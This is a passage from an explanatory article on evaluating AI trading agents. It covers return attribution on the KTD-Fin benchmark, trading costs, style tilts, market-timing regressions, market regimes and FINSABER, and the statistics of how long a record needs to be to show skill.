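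Daniel, Grinblatt and colleagues applied the idea to single stocks in *Measuring Mutual Fund Performance with Characteristic-Based Benchmarks* (1997). They sorted US stocks into 125 portfolios, using five groups each for company size, accounting value relative to price, and past-year return. Their selection measure compares the return of each stock a fund held with the return of its matching portfolio. Across more than 2,500 equity funds from 1975 to 1994, they found some selection ability, especially among aggressive-growth funds, but no ability to time moves between styles.

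Matching avoids the regression's assumption that a style's payoff rises in a straight line with exposure. But it only works for a few styles. Sorting on nine styles with five groups each would create almost two million portfolios, but KTD-Fin has only 300 stocks.

### Ten models and 300 Chinese stocks

The CSI 300 index covers 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each agent started with a million yuan and could trade these stocks once a day for 548 trading days, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The agents could not borrow money or short stocks, and the harness hid the stocks' names and the dates. They saw prices, trading volumes and figures computed from them, but no news or company accounts. They could call six tools, for example to screen or compare stocks, and their orders filled at the next opening price.

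For comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained 18 conventional machine-learning models on data up to 2022. These factor models ranked the stocks by nine price and volume features and held the top 20. Buying and holding the index would have returned 36.9%.

The table shows each language model's return and its attribution, in percent.

| Model | Return | Common | Style | Selection | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
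| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | -0.7 | +70.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +40.0 | +11.8 | -14.9 | +36.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +42.5 | +15.5 | -4.7 | +53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3 | +29.6 | +26.4 | -7.4 | +48.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9 | +29.5 | +17.5 | -13.7 | +33.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +8.3 | +38.3 | +23.6 | -38.5 | +23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 | +38.5 | +23.1 | -43.0 | +18.6 |
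| GLM-5.1 | -3.6 | +39.5 | +27.5 | -61.9 | +5.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | -24.2 | +32.1 | +22.0 | -77.8 | -23.7 |

Five of the ten language models beat the index, as did 14 of the 18 factor models. Even the weakest factor model (+22.7%) finished ahead of the bottom five language models.

The agents made their money from exposure. The common and style parts together added between 47 and 71 points for every agent, 58 on average, and selection subtracted 26 on average. Selection accounts for most of the differences between agents. It ranges from +0.2 to -77.8 points, while the common parts lie within 13 points of each other and the style parts within 17. The bottom four agents earned slightly more from exposure than the other six (61 points against 56 on average). GLM-5.1 had the second-largest gain from exposure but still lost money.

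The two statements can both be true, though they sound contradictory, because one is about the level of returns and the other is about the gaps between agents. The best-known result of Brinson and colleagues can cause the same confusion. They found that the passive mix explained 95.6% of the variation in a plan's return over time, which doesn't explain why one plan did better than another.

### Why the parts do not add up to the return

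Qwen3.6-Plus returned 85.3%, but the parts of its return add up to only 70.3% because the attribution adds daily percentages, while an account compounds them. Two days of +10% add up to 20% but compound to 21%. Volatility has the opposite effect, since a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss adds up to zero but leaves the account down 1%. Gemini-3.1-Pro's account fell by almost half at one point, and the parts of its return add up to more than it earned.

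The parts of GPT-5.5's return in the attribution add up to 36.9%, but its leaderboard return is 61.3%. Compounding explains only about 6 points of that gap, because at a Sharpe ratio of 0.98, a 61.3% return corresponds to daily returns that add up to about 55%. The other 18 points probably come from differences between seeds. The leaderboard gives each model's median run, while the attribution averages all of its runs, so at least one GPT-5.5 run must have done much worse than the median. On average, its runs earned roughly what the index did, although the leaderboard has it 24 points ahead.

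### Trading costs inside the selection term

The four agents with the worst selection also traded the most. KTD-Fin splits the whole portfolio return into common, style and selection parts, with no separate term for costs. The common and style parts come from the agent's weights and the day's market-wide payoffs, so if the returns being split are net of costs, those costs can only show up in selection.

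*From Knowing to Doing* does not say whether the parts of each agent's return are measured after costs, but its numbers are fairly strong evidence that they are. Gemini-3.1-Pro's return and Sharpe ratio, both after costs, imply daily returns that add up to about 25%, and the parts of its return add up to 23.4%. Before costs, the parts would have added up to 20 points more. The same check gives the same result for GLM-5.1.

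Trading costs depend on turnover, which KTD-Fin defines as the sum of all changes in portfolio weights over a year. Gemini's turnover was 101, so on an average day it sold about a fifth of its account and bought the same amount. Buying cost 0.05% and selling 0.15%, an average of 0.10%, so costs took about 10% of the account a year, or 22 points over the whole test.

| Model | Yearly turnover | Estimated costs (points) | Selection before costs (points) |
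|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 7 | +7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 32 | 7 | +6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44 | 10 | +2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 14 | 3 | -2 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 25 | 5 | -8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 3 | -12 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 101 | 22 | -17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 16 | -27 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 22 | -40 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 85 | 19 | -59 |

These estimates are a little low for agents that placed many small orders, because every order cost at least five yuan.

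Without trading costs, selection is negative for seven of the ten models instead of nine. The same four models remain at the bottom, so costs explain part of their losses (more than half for Gemini, a quarter for Kimi) and poor picks explain the rest. Heavy trading alone doesn't ruin an account at these trading costs, since XGBoost, one of the factor models, had the same turnover as Gemini and returned 66.4%.

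Some of the remainder may still not be stock picking. The regression uses close-to-close returns, but orders filled at the opening price, so a new purchase's first-day return is also counted as selection. This could add up to a lot for an agent that replaced a fifth of its account daily.

Luck also affects these results, and the published attribution has no standard errors. If the selection part of an account's return has a standard deviation of 10% a year, its sum over this test has a standard deviation of about 15 points. Claude's +7 and GPT-5.5's -12 are well within that range. Kimi's -59 is outside it, although Kimi held the most concentrated portfolio of the ten and so was the most exposed to bad luck.

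Over one 27-month period, none of ten models given only price data for anonymous stocks showed a clear ability to pick stocks, and three or four were clearly bad at it. Klement (2026) took the attribution as proof of the paper's title, *AI cannot pick stocks*, but the data don't support a claim that broad.

Older work on human funds shows why costs should be reported separately from stock selection. Wermers (2000), in *Mutual Fund Performance*, found that US funds from 1975 to 1994 held stocks that beat the market by 1.3% a year, while their investors earned 1.0% less than the market. Fees and trading costs accounted for 1.6 points of this 2.3-point gap, and holding cash and bonds accounted for the other 0.7. Stock selection added about 0.7% a year. If Wermers had counted these costs as part of selection, as KTD-Fin does, the figure would have been about -0.9%, and managers who could pick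 stocks would have looked as if they couldn't. An agent's owner loses the money in either case, but may be able to cure overtrading with a limit on orders, while bad picks are harder to fix.

### What the agents leaned toward

Zhu and colleagues also averaged the style exposures within each of the two kinds of model. The next table shows the four styles on which the two kinds differ most and two on which they agree, with exposures measured in standard deviations from the average stock.

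| Style | Trained factor models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Intraday momentum | -0.12 | +1.06 |
| Volatility over 60 days | -0.66 | +0.23 |
| Unevenness of trading volume | -0.60 | +0.11 |
| Correlation of volume and return | -0.26 | +0.33 |
| Closeness to the 52-week high | +0.80 | +0.77 |
| Momentum over a year | +0.34 | +0.40 |

The factor models and the language models both bought stocks that had risen over the past year, but the factor models chose the less volatile ones, while the language models tended to pick volatile stocks that had just moved. In one published trace, for example, Step-3.5-Flash asked the screening tool for the 15 stocks with the highest 20-day return and proposed putting 10% of its account into each of the top performers. One of these had risen 9.96% in a day, just under the 10% daily limit on gains for most Chinese stocks.

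In a later test, most language models did not favor exciting stocks. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine newer models write programs that score Chinese stocks. The models could test their programs on data from 2022 and 2023, and the final version then ran unchanged on 2024. The portfolios of all the models except Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leaned toward low volatility. Eight of the nine portfolios leaned toward smaller companies, and seven toward companies with a high accounting value relative to price. The tilt therefore seems to depend on the task, since a model that picks from a list of recent movers every evening ends up with different stocks from one that tests a rule on two years of data.

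The tilts in Quant-Arena also did not separate winners from losers. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both held cheap, low-volatility stocks, but one ended 2024 up 11% and the other down 12%. A model could rank the market passably and still buy the wrong stocks, because the portfolio bought only the 75 highest-ranked of about 3,000. For six of the nine models, the stocks in the second or third tenth of the ranking earned the most on the following day.

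KTD-Fin's nine styles don't include size, accounting value or industry. If its agents leaned toward smaller companies or toward banks, any resulting gain or loss counts as selection. Selection therefore depends on the list of factors just as much as alpha does, which was the objection raised in the previous section.

### Should a deliberate style tilt count as skill?

The factor models in KTD-Fin learned from the same nine measures that the attribution uses as styles, so whatever they learned about which stocks to buy is largely style by definition. The paper doesn't publish an attribution for these models, but one would probably show little selection. Even so, the best of them returned 86.6% and never fell more than 7.4% from a peak, which would satisfy most investors.

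Wermers leaves it to the investor to decide whether to reward style returns. One reason to reward them is that a person or program had to choose the style. But a tilt that never changes is a single bet, and its result depends mostly on which years the test covers. In KTD-Fin, all ten language models gained from style, each by 12 to 29 points. This looks more like a shared habit that happened to suit the test period than ten separate insights.

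The daily exposures allow a finer test, which splits the gain from each style in two:

gain from a style = average exposure × total payoff of the style + sum over days of (exposure that day - average exposure) × payoff that day

If an agent's average exposure to a style is 0.5 and the style returns 20 points over the test, a constant tilt would have earned 10 points. If the agent earned 14, the other 4 came from having more exposure on the days when the style did well. Doing this repeatedly is good evidence of skill, and the constant tilt is worth whatever a fund with the same style would charge. Human managers have a poor record at this kind of timing. Daniel and colleagues found none, and neither did Chan, Chen and Lakonishok (2002), in *On Mutual Fund Investment Styles*, for mutual funds as a group.

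Some of KTD-Fin's styles, such as intraday momentum, require constant trading to maintain. The regression's payoffs leave out the cost of that trading, so that cost is counted in selection instead. As a result, the regression overstates the style returns of agents that chase short-lived styles and understates their stock-picking skill.

### When returns and holdings disagree

Most contests and copy-trading platforms show outsiders only an account's value over time, so a regression on returns is the only option. The regression needs a long record because it estimates the exposures as well as the alpha. Holdings show the exposures directly. Wermers notes that holdings-based selection estimates are about as large as regression alphas but have much smaller standard errors.

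The two methods' estimates of stock-picking skill are only moderately correlated. Across Wermers's funds, stock selection measured from holdings had a correlation of 0.57 with the four-factor alpha of the same stock portfolios, and 0.36 with the alpha of the returns investors received. The methods give more similar results on style. Chan and colleagues ranked funds with each method, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for company size and 0.76 for value versus growth.

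Chan and colleagues then checked which method better predicted later returns for the funds on which the two differed most. Some funds looked like value funds by their holdings and like growth funds by their past returns. In the months when growth stocks did best, these funds earned 5.19% a month. The holdings had predicted 5.12%, and the regression 6.14%. The holdings also gave the closer prediction in the months that favoured value stocks, and for the funds with the opposite mismatch. One likely reason is that the regression used three years of past returns, and a fund's portfolio can change a lot in that time.

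An AI agent can change its portfolio overnight. For example, it might hold volatile stocks for six months while they do well, then calm stocks for the next six months while those do well. Its volatility exposure would average zero over the year, so a regression on returns would count the gains as alpha, while the daily attribution would count them as style. An evaluator who finds sizable alpha but no gains from stock selection should look for shifting styles and check whether the agent timed such a shift well more than once.

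When an agent's holdings show good selection but its alpha is poor, the cause is usually costs or trades that are missing from the holdings record. Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng (2008), in *Unobserved Actions of Mutual Funds*, measured this as the "return gap", a fund's reported return minus the return on its last disclosed holdings. Some funds persistently gained from their unseen actions and others persistently lost, and the gap helped to predict later performance. If the agent's log is complete, the evaluator can calculate the gap daily and report it separately alongside selection.

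## Market timing in rising and falling markets

For most agents, the exposure that matters most is the share of the account held in stocks at any moment. Beta alone can't distinguish a good market timer from an agent that makes the same moves a few weeks late, selling low and buying high, or from one that never changes its holdings, because all three can end a year with the same beta.

### What one average beta hides

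Suppose the market returns +10%, +4%, -4% and -10% in four months. An agent with perfect timing holds an index fund in the two rising months and cash in the two falling ones. If cash earns nothing, the agent earns 10%, 4%, 0% and 0%.

The market's average monthly return is zero and the agent's is 3.5%. The covariance of the two series is 29 squared percentage points and the market's variance is 58, so the plain regression gives a beta of 29/58 = 0.5 and an alpha of 3.5% - 0.5 × 0% = 3.5% a month.

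Neither number describes the agent accurately. Its exposure was 1 in two months and 0 in the other two, never 0.5. It owned only an index fund, so none of the 3.5% came from picking stocks. The whole gain from timing showed up as alpha, which is the bias Jensen warned about. According to *Selection, timing and total performance of equity mutual funds*, the same is approximately true of real funds, whose plain alpha is very close to the sum of selection and timing under realistic market conditions.

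An evaluator can therefore still read a positive alpha as a sign of some skill, but there is much more evidence for skill in stock picking than in timing. An agent that picks stocks every week makes hundreds of choices a year, while the perfect timer's record here consists of one well-placed sale.

### Two regressions with a timing term

The usual repair lets the slope of the fitted line change with the market. Treynor and Mazuy did this in 1966 by adding the square of the market's excess return:

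r(t) = α + β × m(t) + γ × m(t)² + e(t)

As before, r(t) and m(t) are the excess returns of the portfolio and the market. The new coefficient γ measures how much the line curves. A manager whose stock holdings rise with the market's upcoming return will gain more than a straight line predicts in strong months and lose less in weak ones. The points on the scatter plot then curve upward, and γ is positive.

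Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, used a kink instead of a curve:

r(t) = α + β × m(t) + γ × max(0, -m(t)) + e(t)

The last term, max(0, -m(t)), is zero when the market beats T-bills and equals the size of the shortfall when it doesn't. The agent's exposure is therefore β in rising markets and β - γ in falling ones, so γ is how much the agent cut its exposure in falling markets.

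The equation fits the perfect timer's returns exactly, with α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 1. In the worst month, it gives 0 + 1 × (-10%) + 1 × 10% = 0%, which is what the agent earned. The timing term averages (0 + 0 + 4 + 10)/4 = 3.5% a month, which accounts for all the alpha in the plain regression.

The Treynor-Mazuy equation also fits these four months exactly, but with different coefficients. Beta is 0.5, γ is 0.036 (with returns in percent), and alpha is 1.4% a month. Both equations indicate that the agent timed the market, but only this one leaves an alpha that timing doesn't explain, and four months of data are too few to show which is right. The split between timing and selection is rough for longer records too, so an evaluator should say which equation produced it. Free software can fit both equations, including the R package PerformanceAnalytics, which documents them in *Market timing models*.

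Human managers rarely pass these tests. Henriksson and Merton note that Treynor and Mazuy found timing ability in only one of 57 funds. The tests can also overstate or understate timing ability. In the simulations in *Evaluating Mutual Fund Performance*, portfolios drawn at random from US stocks showed signs of market timing on standard measures, even though they had no skill by construction. *A Reexamination of the Market Timing and Security Selection Performance* reports the opposite error for 633 US equity funds from 1984 to 1994. The original Treynor-Mazuy regression gave them negative timing ability, but their timing was positive and significant once the regression allowed for their holdings outside the S&P 500. The same error could easily affect tests of an agent that mixes large stocks with small ones, or stocks with crypto.

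If the harness logs positions, the evaluator can split the gain from the market into a constant part and a timing part, as the previous section did for styles. This avoids having to choose between the curve and the kink. The perfect timer's average exposure is 0.5 and the market's total return is zero, so the constant part is zero. The timing part is 5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14 points, or 3.5 a month.

### An agent that sells after falls

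Many traders, both human and AI, do roughly the opposite of perfect timing. One example is an agent that starts fully invested, then holds the index fund after any month in which it rises and cash after any month in which it falls. The next table shows the agent's results for the same four monthly returns in two different orders. The last two columns come from the plain regression.

| Agent | Market (%) | Agent (%) | Beta | Alpha (% a month) |
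|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always half invested | +10, +4, -4, -10 | +5, +2, -2, -5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Perfect timer | +10, +4, -4, -10 | +10, +4, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +3.5 |
| Sells after falls, market snaps back | -10, +10, -4, +4 | -10, 0, -4, 0 | 0.5 | -3.5 |
| Sells after falls, market moves in runs | -4, -10, +4, +10 | -4, 0, 0, +10 | 0.5 | +1.5 |

In the third row, the agent is invested during each fall and out of the market during each recovery. From the plain regression, its owner would conclude that it is very bad at picking stocks, although it never owned an individual stock. The Henriksson-Merton equation gives α = 0, β = 0 and γ = -1, which means the agent had no exposure when the market rose and full exposure when it fell.

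The fourth row uses the same agent, rule and four market returns in a different order, and alpha rises from -3.5% to +1.5% a month. Selling after falls improves returns when falls continue and reduces them when prices recover, so the result of a test in one market depends as much on the market's pattern as on the agent's ability.

### One regime says little about the next

A regime is a period when a market behaves in one way, such as rising steadily, falling slowly or crashing. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that most published tests of AI trading agents cover six to twelve months of a single regime. One striking example in that survey is TradingAgents, a team of language-model agents that play the roles in a trading firm. Its published Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 come from January to March 2024, when the shares it traded (Apple, Alphabet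 and Amazon) were rallying. Simple trend following could have produced similar ratios in those months.

Wang's six models ranked very differently in different market periods. Ranked by average return in their blind runs, their order in the rising market of 2026 has a rank correlation of -0.09 with their order in the 2022 bear market and 0.37 with their order in 2020 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). GPT-5.6 Luna came second in 2026 and last in 2020, and Claude Haiku 5.5 came first in 2022 and fifth in both other periods. Six models are too few to measure these correlations well, but the 2026 results would have been almost no help in choosing a model for 2022.

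### FINSABER: two decades of US stocks

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test of trading agents across market regimes. Its backtesting framework, FINSABER, covers US stocks from 2004 to 2024. The researchers used it to test two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem gives a language model a layered memory of past events, and FinAgent adds tools and chart reading. Each agent decides daily whether to buy, sell or hold a single stock, and neither can bet against it. The agents' designers had tested them for six months on five or six well-known companies.

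Li and colleagues first repeated the favourable test, on four stocks from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's designers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla. In the rerun, FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. Both results still beat Tesla's shares, which lost 20.5%. On Microsoft, the designers had reported a 23.3% gain. In the rerun, FinMem lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o, while the shares gained 21.2%.

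Extending the test to two decades, or as far back as each stock's history reached, removed most of the agents' remaining advantage. Tesla was the only one of the four stocks on which the agents beat holding the stock, with FinMem earning 42.2% a year against 37.8%. On Netflix, FinMem earned 12.6% a year, while holding the stock earned 23.9%. Even this longer test used four companies now known to be winners.

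For a fairer test, Li and colleagues used four rules to choose stocks again in each time window from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later disappeared from the market. One rule picked five companies at random, another picked stocks that had recently performed well, a third picked low-volatility stocks, and the fourth used a language-model agent from another system. Each rule picked between 63 and 91 different companies across the windows. The agents being tested then traded each stock separately, and the researchers averaged the results.

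| Stocks chosen by | Strategy | Return a year | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 35% |
| Random draw | FinMem | -0.1% | -0.25 | 24% |
| Random draw | FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 28% |
| Recent winners | Buy and hold | 9.9% | 0.38 | 33% |
| Recent winners | FinMem | 3.6% | 0.03 | 23% |
| Recent winners | FinAgent | 14.0% | 0.10 | 21% |

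Buy and hold was significantly better than both agents on random stocks, on recent winners and on calm stocks. FinAgent's average return of 14.0%, which came with a smaller drawdown, is not necessarily an exception. Each figure is an average over many stocks and windows, and a few very large gains can raise the average return without raising the average Sharpe ratio. FinAgent's alpha on recent winners was 6.6% a year, with a p-value of 0.35, so luck alone would produce an alpha at least that large about a third of the time.

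For their regime analysis, Li and colleagues labelled each calendar year a bull year if the S&P 500 gained 20% or more, a bear year if it lost 20% or more, and sideways otherwise. They then averaged the Sharpe ratios of the one-year windows in each group.

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | -0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | -0.38 |
| FinMem | -0.19 | -0.97 |

No active strategy beat buy and hold in bull years. In sideways years, buy and hold scored 0.48 and FinAgent scored slightly above zero. A few old methods, including the statistical forecasting model ARIMA, had positive scores in all three types of market. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

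The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. From 2004 to 2023, the S&P 500 lost more than 20% in only one calendar year, 2008, though 2022 came close. The bear-year column therefore seems to cover many stocks in a single crisis. The language models' training data also covered that crisis, which should have helped them.

Holding half the account in cash does not lower a Sharpe ratio if the cash earns interest, as the agent that decides nothing showed. Caution alone therefore can't turn a ratio of 0.61 into -0.19. The agents must also have been in the market at the wrong times or lost money on trading costs. FinMem paid five to nine times as much in commissions, relative to its size, as FinAgent did. However, long spells in cash do lower the ratio if idle cash earns nothing while the Sharpe ratio subtracts a risk-free rate, which Li and colleagues set at 3%. The betas are better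 evidence of caution. They ranged from 0.20 for FinMem on calm stocks to 0.76 for FinAgent on recent winners.

FINSABER's agents ran on models from 2024, and each judged one stock at a time. Its results don't show how a current model would manage a whole portfolio, which Wang's agents did.

### The 2020 crash in rta-bench-1

Wang's harness records the share of each agent's money held in stocks, which shows each agent's timing without a regression. On average, the agents held 69% in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February 2020 and 14% at the low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%.

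Selling limited the agents' losses during the crash. In six runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agents entered the crash with 90% in stocks and had 11% in stocks at the low. They lost 16.6% over that period, half of SPY's loss, but then missed much of the recovery. Over the whole of 2020, GPT-5.6 Luna's blind runs averaged a gain of 0.9% and a four-factor alpha of -8.4% a year, similar to the third row of the earlier table.

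One likely cause is the information in the agents' prompts. Each prompt labels the market risk-on, neutral, uncertain or risk-off, using readings such as SPY's trend and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. These readings summarise what has already happened, so they look worst near a market low. An agent that follows them will hold the least stock just before a sharp rebound.

The trend-following rule also reacts to past prices, yet it gained 67.4% in 2020. It applies its moving averages to each stock separately, so it can buy back a recovering stock before the whole market looks healthy. Part of its gain came from a list of stocks that Wang chose in hindsight, but the comparison still suggests that buying back in slowly hurt the agents' results more than selling did.

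### Cash rules and short selling

Builders often respond to a bad crash by adding caution to the prompt. Wang tested several such rules on a smaller list of nine stocks and index funds. In the main study of these rules, GPT-5.6 Luna traded each period with two seeds, once with the standard prompt and once with each rule. Two of the prompts required the agent to keep at least 30% or 50% of the account in cash. Another combined four risk rules:

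- at most 25% of the account in one stock;
- at least 30% in cash when the market reading is uncertain or risk-off;
- a stop-loss 8% below the purchase price;
- a preference for stocks above their 200-day average.

The table shows how each change altered the agent's return, in percentage points. The last row comes from a separate study with three models.

| Change | 2022 (slow fall) | 2020 (crash and rebound) |
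|---|---|---|
| Keep at least 30% in cash | +11.9 | -21.4 |
| Keep at least 50% in cash | +24.3 | -24.8 |
| Four risk rules together | +12.6 | -25.5 |
| Permission to sell short | +9.0 | -14.4 |

On average over the three periods, the 30% floor lowered the return by 4.2 points, the 50% floor raised it by 0.1 and the four rules lowered it by 7.5, but none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The rules reliably reduced risk, and the 50% floor made the largest drawdown 18.4 points smaller. The 30% floor lowered the share in stocks by 36.7 points, more than it could have required even from a fully invested agent, so the model cut its stock holdings further than instructed.

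Testing these prompts only on 2022 would have made them look like a clear improvement. Wang's pilot gave a similarly misleading result even though it covered all three periods. It ran three models with one seed each, and the four risk rules raised the return by 7.3 points on average and did better in eight of nine pairs. In the later study, the same four rules lowered the return by 7.5 points.

Wang also split the pilot's gain, 9.0 points in summed daily returns, in the way described above. Holding less stock on average contributed 4.6 points, the timing of moves in and out contributed 3.7, and the choice of stocks contributed 1.0. Trades on decision days account for the small remainder. The rules mainly changed exposure, and whether lower exposure helps depends on what the market does next.

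The short-selling study let three models trade in a long-only account, an account that could also sell short, and a margin account that could hold positions worth up to twice its value. In 2022, the stocks the agents shorted trailed SPY by 1.1% over the next five trading days, so the bets paid off. In 2020, the shorted stocks beat SPY by 2.2% over five days because the agents opened the positions after the crash. No model borrowed money, even when explicitly allowed to. The four-factor alpha was negative in all but one setting.

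### JPMorgan's regime-switching agents

In July 2026, strategists at JPMorgan published a backtest that seems to contradict all this. They built eight agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 中财网's *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026). Each agent uses growth and inflation to classify the economy into one of four states, then moves money between stocks and bonds accordingly. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* lists the states as goldilocks (roughly, good growth with low inflation), reflation, stagflation and risk-off.

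Over two decades of historical data, the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the reference portfolio, a traditional 60/40 mix of stocks and bonds, with lower volatility, according to 李 in *AI基金经理更厉害？*. After adjusting for risk, all eight agents beat both that mix and the bank's own rule-based regime model.

The strategists warned that results from historical simulations do not prove that AI can consistently beat markets. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) quotes them as "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, adds that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. A model trained on text about the 2008 and 2020 crashes can exit stocks at the right time in a simulation without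 recognising the market regime.

Even without that problem, a gain of 0.7 points is small. If an agent's yearly return typically differs from the 60/40 mix by 4 points in either direction, the average difference over 20 years has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the gain. Holding more stocks on average could also produce such a gain. If stocks out-earn bonds by 6 points a year, a constant 72% in stocks would be enough. The best agent's lower volatility makes that explanation less likely, but the bank picked out this agent after seeing all eight results. All eight agents beat the mix, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they traded the same 20 years with closely related models.

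The published accounts don't include how much of its portfolio each agent held in stocks over time. With that record, an evaluator could see whether the gain came from many small shifts or from one or two exits before famous crashes.

### Defining regimes before looking at the results

A period's label can depend more on the labeling rule than on the market. Wang calls 2022 a bear market and 2020 a crash and rebound. Li and colleagues' rule would label both years sideways, since SPY returned -18.6% in 2022 and +17.2% in 2020. It would also label Wang's 2026 period, with its 12.1% gain, sideways. A calendar-year rule also misses a crash that reverses within the same year. With a threshold of 18% instead of 20%, 2022 would move from sideways to bear and change the averages of both groups, so choosing the threshold after seeing the results gives researchers some control over the conclusion.

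The rule for labeling market periods should depend on the claim being tested. Evaluators can label periods by how they turned out if they only want to show that an agent has faced varied conditions. *From Knowing to Doing* uses ten such windows of about 43 trading days, including a "monotone bear" in which the Chinese index lost 6.5% and an "explosive bull" in which it gained 24.3%. Only one window came after the tested model's training cutoff, because the dates after every model's cutoff cover few regimes. But showing that an agent adapts to conditions requires labels that the agent could have known at the time.

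Zhang uses a rule of the second kind, which counts a date as "after a fall" if the Nasdaq 100 is lower than it was 20 entries earlier in Zhang's ledger (about a month), and as calm otherwise. When Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all made a call on the same stock, 97.0% of the cases were unanimous buys in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. On this evidence, the three models hardly reacted to the market, whereas Wang's agents sold most of their stocks in a crash. The two findings are compatible because Zhang's count leaves out days on which a model answered "hold", which could hide growing caution, and because "after a fall" includes small dips as well as crashes.

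A rule based on past returns can be late to recognize a turn in the market. In March 2020 it would have marked the days around the low as "after a fall", just as the recovery began. The rule is fair for judging an agent's decisions because it describes what the agent knew at the time, but it is not a forecast.

Whatever the rule, the evaluator should write it down with its thresholds before running the agent, and apply it unchanged to the agent and the reference portfolio. The report should give the number of separate episodes in each regime along with the number of days or runs. Wang's 91 runs contain only one crash, and more seeds would not add another. For each regime, the report should also give the average share of the portfolio held in stocks next to the return, to show whether the agent changed its exposure or had little throughout.

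### Up-market and down-market scores

Many investors summarise behaviour in rising and falling markets with two capture ratios. Up-capture is the portfolio's average return in the months when the market rose, divided by the market's average return in those months. Down-capture is the same for the months when it fell. The perfect timer scores 100% and 0%. An agent that always holds 60% in an index fund scores 60% on both, which shows that its small losses in a bear market and its small gains in a bull market both come from its lower market exposure.

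The scores can be computed without a regression, and they show differences between rising and falling markets that a single beta would hide. But they don't separate timing from stock selection. Suppose the 60% agent also picks stocks well enough to earn an extra 1% every month. In the example's rising months the market averages +7% and the agent 5.2%, an up-capture of 74%. In the falling months the market averages -7% and the agent -3.2%, a down-capture of 46%. The agent appears to be timing the market, although its exposure stayed at 60%. The Henriksson-Merton regression correctly gives α = 1%, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.

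Both methods also depend on the length of the periods. An agent that sells on Tuesday and buys back on Friday can time the market well or badly within a month that counts as a single rise. The evaluator should therefore measure returns over the interval between the agent's decisions. Wang's agents decide every five trading days, which leaves only about 43 observations in the 2026 period, including just one serious sell-off.

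## Chance, repeated runs and contest winners

An agent that decides once a week makes about 43 decisions in ten months, and a return based on so few decisions can easily be luck. Some of the luck comes from how the market happened to move, and some from the model's random sampling. A longer test reduces the first kind, and averaging repeated runs reduces the second. People also mostly look at the agent with the best result, which was probably luckier than the rest. Correcting for the winner's luck requires knowing how many agents competed.

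### How long a record needs to be

If s is the standard deviation of the regression's daily remainder e(t), an alpha estimated over n days has a standard error of about s/√n per day. Y years contain 252 × Y trading days, and the yearly alpha is 252 times the daily one, so its standard error is

252 × s / √(252 × Y) = (s × √252) / √Y

The numerator is the standard error after one year. The standard error shrinks with the square root of time, so the t-statistic grows with it:

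expected t = (true yearly alpha / one-year standard error) × √Y

In Wang's runs, the median standard error for about a year of data was 7.2%. An agent with a true alpha of 5% a year, which would be an excellent record for a fund manager, therefore has an expected t of only 0.69 after one year. Expected t grows with the square root of the number of years, so it reaches 2 after (2 × 7.2 / 5)² = 8.3 years. Even then, the agent has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because its measured t varies around 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.

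| True alpha per year | Expected t after one year | Years until expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance that t exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.28 | 52 | 105 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 8.3 | 17 |
| 10% | 1.39 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Recording returns every hour instead of every day does not shorten the wait. Each of the extra observations carries proportionally less of the alpha, and the number of periods per year, 252 for daily returns, cancels out of the formula. Lower unexplained volatility does shorten the wait. If an agent spread its money over 40 stocks instead of ten, and their unexplained returns were independent, s would halve and the eight years would become two. Few agents will ever have an eight-year live record, since companies replace their models within months.

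The Sharpe ratio is just as hard to measure. For ordinary daily returns, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over Y years is close to 1/√Y, so the 95% interval after one year is about 2 × 1.96 = 3.9 wide. Wang resampled the returns of 26 leaderboard entries and also got a median interval width of 3.9. An agent with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.0 after one year could have a true one anywhere from about -1 to 3. Narrowing the interval to a width of 1 would take about 15 years of returns.

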